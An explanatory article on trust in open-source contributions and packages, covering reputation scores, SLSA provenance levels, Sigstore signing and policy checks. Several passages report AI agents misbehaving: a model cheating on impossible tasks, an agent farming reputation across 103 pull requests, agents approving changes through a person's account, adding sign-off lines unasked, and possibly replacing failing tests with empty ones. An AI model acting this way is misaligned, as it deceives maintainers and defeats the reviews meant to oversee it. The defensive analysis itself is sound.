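Vouch relies on a maintainer to judge each contributor. Good Egg, an open-source tool from the developer group 2ndSetAI, uses the contributor's past pull requests instead. When a contributor opens a pull request, the tool looks up their record across GitHub and posts a score as a comment, which maintainers can use to decide how closely to review the pull request. According to 2ndSetAI's *Good Egg*, AI has made pull requests so easy to generate that opening one no longer shows real investment. Hashimoto built Vouch for the same reason.

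The example workflow in Good Egg's documentation uses GitHub's ordinary trigger, which normally can't post comments on pull requests from forks because its token is read-only. A project that wants scores for strangers may therefore need the privileged trigger, which Vouch uses.

### From a graph to a fraction

The first version built a graph, a network in which contributors and projects were points joined by links, with weights based on people's contributions. 2ndSetAI calls the next step personalized graph scoring. Methods of this kind usually resemble PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. They model a random walk along the links that sometimes returns to a chosen starting point, and they give the highest scores to the points the walk reaches most often. If the starting point is the project that received the pull request, Dana's work on another date library can raise her score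 with Ana and Ben more than her work on a game.

The second version combined the graph score with the age of the account and the contributor's merge rate. It used logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by learning from past cases how much weight each factor deserves. The third version, now the default, uses only the merge rate:

score = merged / (merged + closed)

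If projects have merged 90 of Dana's pull requests and closed 10 without merging them, her score is 0.9. Pull requests that are still open don't count. The default thresholds are 0.7 for high trust and 0.3 for medium. An account less than a year old gets a notice called Fresh Egg, which doesn't affect its score. Good Egg doesn't score bots, or anyone who already has a merged pull request in the repository.

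A fraction needs much less data than a graph of contributors and projects, and contributors with low scores can see why. Projects can still choose either of the older versions. In all versions, the score depends on maintainers' past decisions, and maintainers sometimes merge bad code and reject good code.

The fraction also discards useful information. Someone with one merged pull request and none closed scores 1.0, higher than Dana, unless the tool treats a single pull request as too little data. And a closed pull request isn't always a bad one. Raskin and colleagues found maintainers rejecting changes as slop because the author had taken over an issue assigned to someone else, because the maintainer refused AI-generated code on principle, or only because the code looked AI-generated. Good contributors also propose changes without knowing whether a project wants them. Each refusal lowers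 their score, so contributors who care about their score have a reason to stick to small fixes that maintainers are unlikely to refuse.

### Merge rates at OpenClaw and elsewhere

OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent that Cline's unauthorized release installed, has an extreme version of the problem Good Egg addresses. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that the project received two pull requests a week in December 2025 and 3,400 a week by February. One contributor submitted 106 in a day, with a median of three seconds between them. Maintainers merged about 48% of pull requests before the surge and less than 9.3% after it.

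The merge rate was 8.2% for first-time contributors, 10.3% for people with two to five pull requests and 18.6% for those with more. Bathija expects pull requests to need sender reputation, as email did once spam became common. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI review tools and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests, so the company would benefit if more projects relied on automatic filtering.

A contributor's record seems somewhat informative, since the most prolific group's merge rate was more than twice the newcomers'. But reputation may not be the cause, because people whose first attempts fail often give up, and those who continue learn what the project wants. Over 80% of the prolific group's pull requests still weren't merged, so a maintainer couldn't rely on the record to judge a particular change.

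These rates also show how much a Good Egg score depends on where somebody contributes. Someone with a typical record from the prolific group and no work elsewhere would get a low rating once OpenClaw had closed their other pull requests. At the project's merge rate before the surge, the same person would get a medium rating. Duplicate fixes also lower scores, even when they are good, because a project needs only one. Bathija found six people who had independently fixed the same bug.

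Some of OpenClaw's newcomers made useful contributions despite having no record. In GitHub's *openclaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a maintainer says a good proportion of the first-time pull requests they merged came from people who weren't developers. These contributors had a specific problem, used an agent to write a change and worked with the maintainers to finish it.

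The name on a pull request can also matter. In five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined, projects merged 41% of agents' pull requests, almost all of them Devin's, and 80% of people's. The gap disappeared among changes that someone other than the author had approved. Among the rest, projects merged only 12% of agents' changes but 61% of people's, most of which their authors merged themselves. In crewAI, one of the five repositories, the same code deletion succeeded when a person proposed it and stalled when a bot account did.

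Insiders who merge their own work can therefore build a high merge rate without persuading anyone else to accept it. Unless Good Egg leaves such merges out, a stranger could do the same by opening and merging pull requests in their own repository. A high score also doesn't show that a person wrote the code. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, a rate that would earn a high score.

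### Using a score to look for attackers

A merge rate is of limited use to a project worried about attackers. The project might prefer to rank accounts by how likely GitHub is to suspend them, but even a ranking that does well at the top can miss most of the accounts that GitHub suspends. In an invented example, a ranking covers 3,000 authors, and GitHub later suspends 60 of them, or 2%.

Suppose GitHub suspends 60 accounts, and 10 of them are among the 25 ranked as most suspect. The precision (the share of flagged accounts that were suspended) is then 40%, whereas a random 25 would probably have included one suspended account or none. But those 10 are only 17% of all the suspended accounts. A project that blocked all 25 would turn away 15 people GitHub never suspended and let in the 50 other people it did suspend.

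A common measure of a whole ranking is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen suspended account ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen account that isn't suspended. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If the example's ranking scatters the other 50 suspended accounts at random, the 10 at the top outrank nearly every account that isn't suspended, and the 50 outrank about half. The AUC is then roughly (10 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 60, or 0.58, not far above random. Such a ranking could help a maintainer choose a few accounts to examine. It would be almost useless for clearing anyone, because GitHub suspends 1.7% of the accounts outside the top 25, compared with 2% of all accounts.

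Suspension is also a weak stand-in for malice. GitHub suspends accounts for reasons unrelated to malicious code, as it did with Russian developers in 2022 (Squires, 2022, *github suspending russian accounts*). Some of the 15 other accounts in the example could also belong to attackers GitHub hadn't caught. Squires complains that GitHub deleted the suspended developers' contributions instead of freezing the accounts. If GitHub still does this, data collected after a suspension will leave out some of the people a study is looking for.

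### ARMS: a score for security habits

Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, propose scoring contributors on security instead of merges. They argue that reputation is less necessary for ordinary behaviour, because a contributor can supply tests that show whether the code works. Tests are much worse at showing that code is secure, so evidence about the author could be more useful there. ARMS (Actor Reputation Metric Systems) is a design with planned experiments, not a working tool. It has seven signals:

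| Signal | Example of what ARMS would measure |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the person's code | How severe they were and how long the fix took |
| Vulnerable dependencies | How many of the person's projects use them |
| Security scanning | Whether anyone deals with the alerts |
| Integrity guarantees | How many projects sign their code |
| Branch protection | How many branches have it |
| Security policy | Whether people can report vulnerabilities privately |
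| Automated workflows | How many projects use them for security |

Each signal gets a score from 0 to 1, and work on widely used packages counts for more. In the simplest version, ARMS multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

R₀ = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇

S₁ to S₇ are the seven scores and α₁ to α₇ are their weights, which Kalu and colleagues would set by experiment. ARMS then adjusts the sum for how long the person has contributed and how well connected they are to other contributors, and compares the result with everyone else's.

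The last five signals describe how a repository is set up, so they count only for people who control one. Suppose the developer who fixed British dates has perfect scores on the first two signals but runs no project. With equal weights, the developer gets 2/7, or 0.29, while a maintainer with seven perfect scores gets 1. Kalu and colleagues want missing signals to count as unknown rather than bad, but in a plain sum a missing signal counts the same as a zero. If ARMS averaged only the known signals, the developer would score 1 on very little evidence. Kalu and colleagues mention the option of reporting the amount of evidence separately from the score, which would solve this.

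ARMS would advise maintainers and leave the decision to them. It might recommend a smaller pull request or additional review for a contributor with a short history. For a low scorer in a widely used project, it might recommend two reviewers or keeping the person away from critical code. High scorers would get a faster review under the usual rules. Good Egg posts its score on the pull request, whereas Kalu and colleagues would show scores only to the maintainers concerned, and only if the contributor agreed. They still expect scoring to discourage some contributors, so they recommend it only for critical projects such as the Linux kernel.

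Good Egg does not address stolen accounts. In 2018, attackers got into the account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, and published malicious packages. A reputation score would have made those packages look safer because it would have been based on the maintainer's history.

### Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. According to CSO Online (2026), the agent offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as credentials and said it was happy to start small. Its GitHub account was created on 1 February, and within two weeks the agent had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories. The account's profile didn't identify it as an AI agent.

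It's unclear how many of the 103 were merged. CSO Online reports 23 commits across 22 of the projects, but a commit isn't the same as a merged pull request, and the count may include commits in the account's own forks. The agent claimed at least six merges in OpenClaw alone, but with 23 commits across 22 projects, no project can have more than two. The agent may have exaggerated, or the two figures may count different things.

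Good Egg's score for the account depends less on the number of merges than on what happened to the other pull requests:

| Merged | Closed | Still open | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | High |
| 23 | 9 | 71 | 0.72 | High |
| 23 | 40 | 40 | 0.37 | Medium |
| 23 | 80 | 0 | 0.22 | Low |
| 6 | 0 | 97 | 1.00 | High |
| 6 | 97 | 0 | 0.06 | Low |

Maintainers often merge an obvious fix quickly and leave a doubtful one open for weeks. An account that opens a hundred pull requests at once could therefore score high at first and then drop as projects closed the ones they didn't want. Projects that had already merged one of its changes wouldn't see a score. The Fresh Egg notice would have been a better warning, since the account was only days old.

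ARMS would probably have recommended additional checks, because the account had almost no history. But a smaller pull request is one of those checks, and the agent had already offered to start small. The accepted changes had also passed human review, and Socket found nothing malicious in them.

The account advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Socket infers that it was farming reputation, or generating activity to look trustworthy. Socket sells protection against malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But the concern doesn't depend on the agent's motives, because in a few days it collected credentials that a person working alone might have needed months to earn.

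Superagent's *Contributor Trust*, a commercial score, treats bulk contributions and pull requests scattered across many repositories as signs of risk. It would presumably have flagged Kai Gritun, but an attacker could divide the same work among fifty accounts that each open two pull requests a week.

High volume is also becoming more common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Their share of merged pull requests in the study rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The study didn't check whether these accounts used AI. Most belonged to project members or collaborators, so a filter for high volume would catch many trusted insiders.

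### XZ Utils: a reputation built over years

XZ Utils is a widely used open-source compression tool. In March 2024, somebody accidentally discovered that it contained a backdoor, hidden code that could give attackers full control of affected systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after joining the project in October 2021, making harmless contributions and eventually becoming a co-maintainer.

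Kalu and colleagues say ARMS would have given the attacker, Jia Tan, a low reputation. They judge the account as of October 2021, when it was nine months old. Its earlier contributions were all in private repositories, and its first public pull request added features instead of fixing problems. Many honest newcomers would look the same. ARMS's advice for a short history is to check the work more carefully, but Jia Tan's early work would have passed because nothing was wrong with it.

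By the time anyone discovered the backdoor, Jia Tan had an account more than three years old and helped run an important package. Time in the community, connections and the package's popularity would all have raised the ARMS score. As a co-maintainer, Jia Tan might also have earned points on the last five signals by turning on security settings. ARMS would probably have rated the attacker well when the rating mattered most. Kalu and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that no reputation system works against an insider who builds trust deliberately, which undermines their use of XZ Utils as an example. Good Egg would not have helped either, because it stops scoring people after their first merge in a project.

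Kalu and colleagues add that such attacks take the attacker a lot of effort. Jia Tan spent more than two years on this one. An agent could greatly reduce that effort by making small, useful fixes from many accounts while its operator does something else. The agent can't make an account older, so account age is a little harder to fake than a list of merges, but an attacker can open accounts now and use them in two years.

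### When the model behind an account changes

A merge history helps predict future contributions only if the same person or model is still doing the work. People's skills and habits usually change slowly, but an agent's operator can switch models between one pull request and the next while the account keeps its name and score. In Ghosh's experiment with impossible tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more often than Opus 5.5, and adding one sentence to the instructions nearly eliminated Sonnet's cheating. A developer can change the model or the instructions in a minute, and a merge history doesn't show either change.

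A contributor's Good Egg score would fall slowly if their work got worse, because old and new pull requests have equal weight. Suppose Dana, with her 90 merged and 10 closed pull requests, hands all her work to an agent and projects refuse everything it submits. After 28 refusals, her score is 90/128, or 0.70, and she still rates high. Giving recent work more weight, as ARMS might, would lower her score sooner.

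Kalu and colleagues propose tying an agent's reputation to a particular version and recording when the publisher withdraws that version. That could work for agents published in a registry with signed descriptions. On GitHub, maintainers often can't tell whether a model wrote a change, or which one. At Bashi AI, Manji linked 657 of 786 merged pull requests to agents, and 428 of those had no marker identifying an agent. GitHub's author field showed only which account had opened each pull request.

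Even with reliable labels, maintainers would have to decide whether an agent keeps its score when it switches to a new model. If the score resets to zero, agents that update every few months will always look like newcomers. If it carries over, maintainers are assuming that the new model behaves like the old one.

The score makes more sense as a rating of the person who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what to submit. That person can be careful or careless regardless of how strong the model is, and is still there after the model is updated. Good Egg roughly does this for people who use Claude Code, because the agent works through the user's own account. It gives no score to accounts it recognizes as bots, such as Copilot's and Devin's. For an account like Kai Gritun's, maintainers would have a score but wouldn't know whose judgement it measured.

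## The SLSA Source Track: recording who wrote and approved a change

Source provenance records how a particular change reached a project, so it can be useful even when nobody knows the contributor. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public specification for evidence about how people write, build and distribute software. Version 1.2 added a Source Track, which covers the history of a project's code. The older Build Track covers how a package is made from that code.

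### The four levels

SLSA's *Source* sets requirements for revisions, which are exact snapshots of a repository's files. The requirements are grouped into levels, and each level adds to the one before. The evidence about a revision comes mainly from the host, the service that stores the repository and enforces its rules.

| Level | What it requires | What the attestations add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system, such as Git | Which revision this is, and its level |
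| 2 | A full history that nobody can rewrite | Who changed the branch, when, and which rules the host enforced |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the project's own rules on chosen branches and tags | Which of those rules covered this revision |
| 4 | Agreement from two trusted people on every change to a protected branch | That the two-person rule was in force |

The history requirements also forbid moving or deleting tags. The attacker who tampered with Trivy's actions in March relied on moving tags.

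From Level 2, the host has to create source provenance as the branch changes, so that nobody can write a convenient history afterwards. (A SLSA page on verification puts the start at Level 3, probably because a late draft reorganized the levels.)

Level 3 makes it harder to suspend a rule quietly. If Bashi AI had been at Level 3, merging a pull request while a script had switched off required approvals would have broken the rule's continuity. The company could then have claimed continuous enforcement only from a later revision.

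The host can choose its own format for the detailed provenance, which might include who reviewed a change, how they logged in and what the tests found. The host or another trusted authority also issues a summary attestation in a standard format, which lists the repository, the revision, the issuer and the highest level reached. One of SLSA's examples uses a GitHub workflow as the other authority. The summary format's list of permitted levels stops at 3, which looks like an oversight.

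Suppose the date library reaches Level 3 and a company wants to use it. The company's software checks that a trusted issuer signed the summary, and that the summary matches the downloaded revision and the main branch. Without the branch check, an attacker could offer a genuine revision from an experimental branch with weaker rules. These checks don't assess the quality of the code.

### When an agent takes part in a two-person review

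SLSA defines a trusted person as a human the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to each change, either as uploader and reviewer or as two reviewers. An agent's approval doesn't count as one of the two.

| Case | People who agreed | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot writes a change for Ana, and Ben approves it | Ben, and arguably Ana | Unclear |
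| Ana approves a change she asked an agent to write | Ana | No |
| One agent approves another's change | Nobody | Only if the project has exempted the agent |
| Ana runs two agents through two accounts, and one approves the other's change | Ana at most | No, but the record may show two people |

The first case is unclear because SLSA doesn't define who counts as the uploader of an agent's work. Copilot pushes the commits from its own account, so on a literal reading Ben is the only trusted person involved and the project needs another reviewer. A project could instead treat Copilot as Ana's tool and Ana as the uploader. Neither Ana nor Ben could then add code alone, which is the main protection against a malicious insider. But this reading protects less against mistakes, because Ana may never have looked at the change. If she had used Claude Code through her own account, she would be the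 uploader on record and Ben's approval would be enough, even if she had read no more of the code.

In the second case, Ana is one person no matter how many roles she has. GitHub doesn't count her approval of Copilot's work toward the approval rule because it has a record that she assigned the task. If her agent worked through a separate bot account, GitHub might not link that account to her and could count her approval.

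In the third case, the project would need to use SLSA's exception for a "trusted robot", which can let automation merge changes without two reviewers. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and bots that move code between repositories. A trusted robot acts only in defined contexts, and no one person can influence its identity or code. Coding agents fit this definition poorly, because one developer can change what an agent does by rewriting its instructions, and a stranger may do the same through prompt injection, without changing its code. SLSA suggests looking for evidence that the robot's own software came from reviewed source and a secure build. That evidence could cover an agent's harness, but it wouldn't cover the prompt. An earlier SLSA draft listed guidance on trusted robots as unfinished.

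A project that exempts an agent can presumably still claim Level 4. The summary's standard fields can't record exceptions, so a user who checks only the level may assume that two people agreed to a change that nobody read. The project can avoid this by adding its own property to the summary.

The fourth case is the hardest to detect because a host can authenticate accounts but can't verify who is using them. Agents at Bashi AI, for example, approved changes through Manji's account. An attestation that two people had agreed to a change could therefore have a valid signature and still be false. SLSA is considering a ban on logging in with bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The ban would stop an agent that has only such a token from approving changes. A host could also require approvers to touch a physical security key, but an approver could do that without reading the change.

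Approval at Level 4 has to cover the final revision. If Ben approves a pull request and Copilot then pushes a correction, people have to review the correction too. Agents can produce corrections much faster than people can read them, so this requirement could take up a lot of reviewers' time.

### Author names and signatures

Git copies the author's name on a commit from the user's settings without verifying it, so anyone can make a commit under another person's name or Copilot's. A co-author line is ordinary text in the commit message, and adding one is voluntary.

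Copilot cloud agent's commits list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Since March, the commit messages have also linked to the session logs, where a reviewer can look for the reasons behind a change.

A signature is stronger evidence of authorship than a name because it ties the commit to a private key. Copilot didn't sign its commits at first, so projects that required signatures couldn't use it. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* (2025) concluded that it was time to relax the requirement. Copilot began signing in April 2026, and its commits now appear as "Verified" and meet the requirement, according to GitHub.

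The signature doesn't identify the model or the instructions. Suppose Copilot makes two commits to the date library, one following Ana's careful instructions and one following a malicious bug report. Both commits have valid signatures. The signature covers the commit message, so nobody can replace Ana's name or the link to the logs without invalidating the signature. But the co-author line shows only that Ana assigned the task. She may not have read the result or accepted responsibility for it. If an agent on her laptop signs with her key, the signature looks the same as one on code she typed herself.

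### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The original rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* was meant to record both the model and the person responsible. Contributors who used AI were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version. They also had to add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they had the right to submit the code. The rule forbade agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line and made the person who signed fully responsible for the contribution.

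The kernel developers dropped the Assisted-by line within the year. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording what the model had done, such as design or tests. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines.

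In a related thread on LKML, the kernel's mailing list, a developer argued that the rule was unenforceable and penalized honest contributors, because others could deny using AI and maintainers couldn't prove otherwise. Another LKML message reported that the line appeared on 706 commits in an early test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and called for the project to enforce the rule or drop it.

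The documentation included the shorter form by September, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. On 8 October, the kernel's Maintainers Summit agreed to remove the line altogether. The news site LWN counted the line on 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). By 5 November, the line was gone from the Linux kernel documentation, which still bars agents from adding Signed-off-by lines.

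Without the line, maintainers can't search for commits labelled with a model's name if that model turns out to make a particular kind of error. But so few commits were labelled that the search would have missed most of the model's work, and a missing label was never good evidence that a person had written the code.

The Signed-off-by line seems more useful because it names someone who has to answer for the change, whatever tools they used, but it's only text. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test in which one agent added the line without its user's approval and another disclosed nothing. Both followed the kernel's rules once the repository had a file pointing them to the documentation. The current rules for fixing bugs also tell AI assistants never to send anything themselves, so a person should at least handle each patch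 before the maintainers see it.

### gittuf: checking repository rules without trusting the host

Most of SLSA's evidence is reliable only if the repository's host is honest and secure. In one attack that SLSA cites, somebody compromised the PHP project's own Git server and added two malicious commits. An attacker with that much control might also be able to issue false attestations.

gittuf is an open-source tool that reduces this dependence by keeping the rules, and signed evidence that people followed them, in the repository itself. SLSA mentions it as one way to manage contributors' keys and protect branches and tags.

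Ana and Ben could use gittuf to require both their signatures for any change to the main branch. They would first sign a policy containing this rule and their public keys. Each time the branch changed, gittuf would add a signed entry to a log. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. Anyone with a copy of the repository could use the log to check every change against the policy in force at the time.

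An attacker who took over the server could add a commit but couldn't produce Ana's and Ben's signatures, so the check would fail. Users still have to run the check, and they need a reliable way to get the first public keys, because an attacker could otherwise give them a false policy with different keys. If Ben approves a change by clicking a button on GitHub, the evidence of his approval depends on GitHub again unless he also signs with his own key.

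gittuf can't tell who is using a key. If Ana's laptop holds both keys and her agent can use them, the agent can satisfy the two-signature rule alone.

### Assay: approvals that expire when the code changes

Suppose Ben approves the date library's parser, the part that interprets dates, after its tests pass. The next day an agent edits the table of date conventions that the parser reads. The parser's own files haven't changed, but the test results and Ben's approval may no longer be valid.

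Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, propose tying each verdict to a fingerprint of the code it covers and everything that code depends on. Assay divides a project into modules, which are usually directories. In simplified form, the fingerprint of module m is:

F(m) = H(contents of m, F(d₁), …, F(dₙ))

H is a function that computes a fingerprint, and d₁ to dₙ are the modules that m uses directly. Modules that depend on each other share a fingerprint. An edit to the date table changes the table's fingerprint and therefore the parser's, so Assay marks Ben's approval as out of date. An edit to a module the parser doesn't use doesn't affect the approval.

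Tiwari and colleagues tested this on five public repositories by choosing modules at random and treating them as edited. With four edited modules, people or agents would have to repeat 7.9% of the verdicts in FastAPI, which has 195 modules, and 81.9% in Gin, which has seven. Tying verdicts to the whole repository would mean repeating all of them. Tying each verdict only to its own module would miss 23% to 68% of the verdicts that needed repeating.

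Assay uses these verdicts to decide whether a change can be merged. Authors can't approve their own claims. A person must approve any drop in the number of tests run and any change that could affect a large or risky part of the project. The
second requirement applied to edits in 8 of FastAPI's modules and 4 of Gin's.

In 12 scripted scenarios on a twelve-file Python project, the gate allowed all three honest changes and blocked the other nine, including one in which the author had deleted a failing test. But the gate's designers also designed the scenarios, and no AI model took part, so the experiment can't show how well Assay would work against an agent looking for gaps. Since the gate counts tests without identifying them, an agent might replace a failing test with an empty one without changing the count. Tiwari and colleagues plan to track individual tests.

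Assay is also less suitable than gittuf for convincing outsiders. It signs and checks its records with the same secret key, so anyone who can verify a record can also forge one. An agent that can read the key could forge records too, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend leaving the key with the program that runs the agent's commands.

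## SLSA and Sigstore: recording how a package was built

Source provenance covers code only up to the repository, so users need separate evidence of how a package was built. SLSA's Build Track specifies what build provenance must contain and how hard it must be to forge. npm and PyPI use Sigstore signatures for this provenance.

### What an attestation contains

Suppose Ana and Ben release version 3.1 of the date library from a workflow on GitHub. In simplified form, the attestation might look like this:

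| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | date-library 3.1, fingerprint 7c1e…94 | Ties the statement to one exact file |
| Builder | GitHub Actions, on GitHub's own runner | Identifies the platform that ran the build |
| Build type | GitHub Actions workflow | Explains how to read the parameters |
| External parameters | Ana and Ben's repository, the file release.yml, the main branch | Lists the inputs that somebody outside the platform chose |
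| Resolved dependencies | The repository at commit 52b0…e1 | Identifies the exact source, and ideally everything else the build downloaded |

SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted because whoever starts a build can choose them. For example, an attacker could build the wrong repository on the platform, which would record the build accurately. Users therefore have to compare the recorded parameters with the ones they expect. They don't need to check the platform's internal settings, because they already trust the platform if they rely on its record.

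The list of dependencies is less reliable because SLSA requires only a best effort to make it complete, even at the highest build level. The list may therefore omit a tool that the workflow downloaded.

### Signing without a stored key

Maintainers used to sign packages with a key they kept themselves. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) points out that a thief can steal such a key, and that the signature doesn't link the package to any source code. Sigstore replaces the maintainer's key with one that a workflow creates for a single release. When Ana starts the release workflow, the following happens:

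1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short-lived statement, signed by GitHub, of which repository, workflow file and branch the job belongs to.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the workflow.
3. The workflow signs the attestation with the private key and then discards the key.
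4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and the time.
5. The workflow presents an identity token to the registry, which compares it with the trusted publisher that Ana registered. If the repository and workflow file match, the registry issues a short-lived upload credential and accepts the package with its attestation.

The certificate soon expires, so somebody who installs the library a year later needs the log as evidence that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid. Ana and Ben can also search the log for signatures in their workflow's name that they don't recognize.

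Trusted publishing and Sigstore rely on the same kind of identity token, so maintainers who use one can adopt the other with little extra work. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub action produce attestations by default. npm also generates provenance automatically for packages that use trusted publishing, though maintainers can turn it off (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025).

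Registering a trusted publisher doesn't automatically disable older ways of uploading to the registry. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. A setting like npm's, which refuses uploads made with stored tokens, would have blocked 20 of the releases but not the other 21, because the attackers behind those had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

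npm's staged publishing adds a person to the process. The workflow uploads a version, and a maintainer later approves it on the website or the command line. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends limiting the workflow to staged uploads, so that a hijacked workflow can't release anything alone. Since September, maintainers have had to wait for a malware scan to finish before they can approve a staged version, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a package have several trusted publishers. A project with nightly and stable releases, like Cline, can now give each its own workflow without keeping a long-lived token for one of them.

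### Checking a package before installing it

Signatures protect users only if somebody checks them. SLSA's *Build* describes a procedure that the company with the booking site could follow. The company first lists the builders it trusts, the signers who may vouch for each one, and the highest level it will credit them with. For every package, its software then checks four things:

1. The signature is valid and comes from a signer that may vouch for this builder.
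2. The fingerprint in the attestation matches the file the company downloaded.
3. The builder is one the company trusts at the level it requires.
4. The source repository, the workflow and the other external parameters match what the company expects for this package. An unfamiliar parameter should cause a refusal.

The first three checks can be the same for every package. For the fourth, the company has to know where each package is supposed to come from. npm puts a checkmark on the web page of any package with provenance, as Adventures in Nodeland notes, but the checkmark doesn't show whether the package came from the right source.

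A registry can run these checks when a package arrives, which protects all its users. The company still benefits from running them itself, because its own checks also protect it if the registry is compromised or someone alters a file in transit.

Maintainers can set expectations about where and how a package should have been built, for example by publishing the name of their repository and workflow. In the Go programming language, the package's name gives the expected source because it is the source's address. Otherwise, a tool can accept the first version it sees and check whether later versions were built differently. Python's lock files, which list the exact packages a project uses, can allow a similar check by recording attestation data. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that users of such a file would have noticed when an attacker uploaded releases of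 one project directly to PyPI.

Comparing versions can block legitimate releases. Since November 2025, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had an optional rule that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tried the rule on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. One release caused 14 of these failures. A maintainer had published it by hand, as a security fix for an old version of the package semver, after newer versions already had provenance.

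pnpm's rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all 17 in packages whose earlier releases had evidence to compare with. But the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of their own. In 13 cases, provenance from any repository the attacker controlled would have been enough, because the rule checks that provenance exists but not which repository it names. A policy that specifies the repository would reject provenance from any other.

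A policy can also be too specific. Certificates include the branch or tag that the workflow ran on, and many projects make a new tag for every release. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full signing identity across versions, 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures raised an alert. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring a specific repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking branches only for projects that release from maintenance branches.

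### The three build levels

SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above Level 0, which has no requirements. Each level includes the requirements of the one below.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project builds its packages in a consistent way, and the build platform automatically generates provenance, which the project distributes. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned. | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
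| 2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance itself. Users check that it is authentic. | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps. | Tampering during the build |

Anyone can forge Level 1 provenance. At Level 2, a forger has to attack the build platform or the build itself, though this may be easy, according to SLSA. SLSA requires the platform to have some control that stops its users from changing the provenance, but sets no minimum strength for it.

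Level 3 sets a much higher standard. The full specification from SLSA requires the platform to guarantee that:

- A build can't access the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance.
- Builds that run at the same time can't influence each other.
- A build can't leave anything behind that affects the next one, so each build starts in a fresh environment.
- A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The output must be the same with or without the cache.
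- Nobody can influence a build through a remote service that the platform opens, unless the provenance records the interaction.

These rules apply even between two builds of the same project, so they would prohibit a shared cache like the one that linked Cline's issue-sorting and release jobs.

The signing secrets need separate protection because a build runs a lot of code that the project's maintainers didn't write. If a malicious testing package can reach the signing key, it can sign any statement in the project's name. At Level 3, the key stays in a secure system that only the build service can use. A trusted part of the platform also has to generate or verify every field of the provenance, except the names and fingerprints of the finished files, which the build steps may supply.

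npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA, which leaves a gap that attackers exploited at TanStack in May 2026. On GitHub, a project can reach Level 3 by building its packages with a shared workflow that its own developers don't control. Users then have to trust whoever maintains the shared workflow. Their policy also has to check two repositories, because the signer's name in the certificate refers to the shared workflow's repository and a separate field identifies the project's source.

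Level 3 still covers only what SLSA calls a "well-intentioned build". The platform doesn't have to stop Ana from writing a workflow that downloads and runs an unsafe program, or from sending part of the work to a machine outside the platform. Level 3 also doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the company that runs the platform.

### One policy, three packages

Suppose the booking company accepts a file as the date library only if the signature and fingerprint are valid and GitHub Actions built the file from Ana and Ben's repository with their release workflow. It receives three packages. A stranger made the first from an altered copy of the library. Ben built the second on his laptop during a GitHub outage. The release workflow built the third after a thief used Ana's account to get a harmful change into the main branch.

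| Check | Stranger's copy | Ben's laptop | Harmful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from a trusted builder | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Matching fingerprint | Pass | Nothing to compare | Pass |
| Expected repository and workflow | Fail | Nothing to compare | Pass |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Install |

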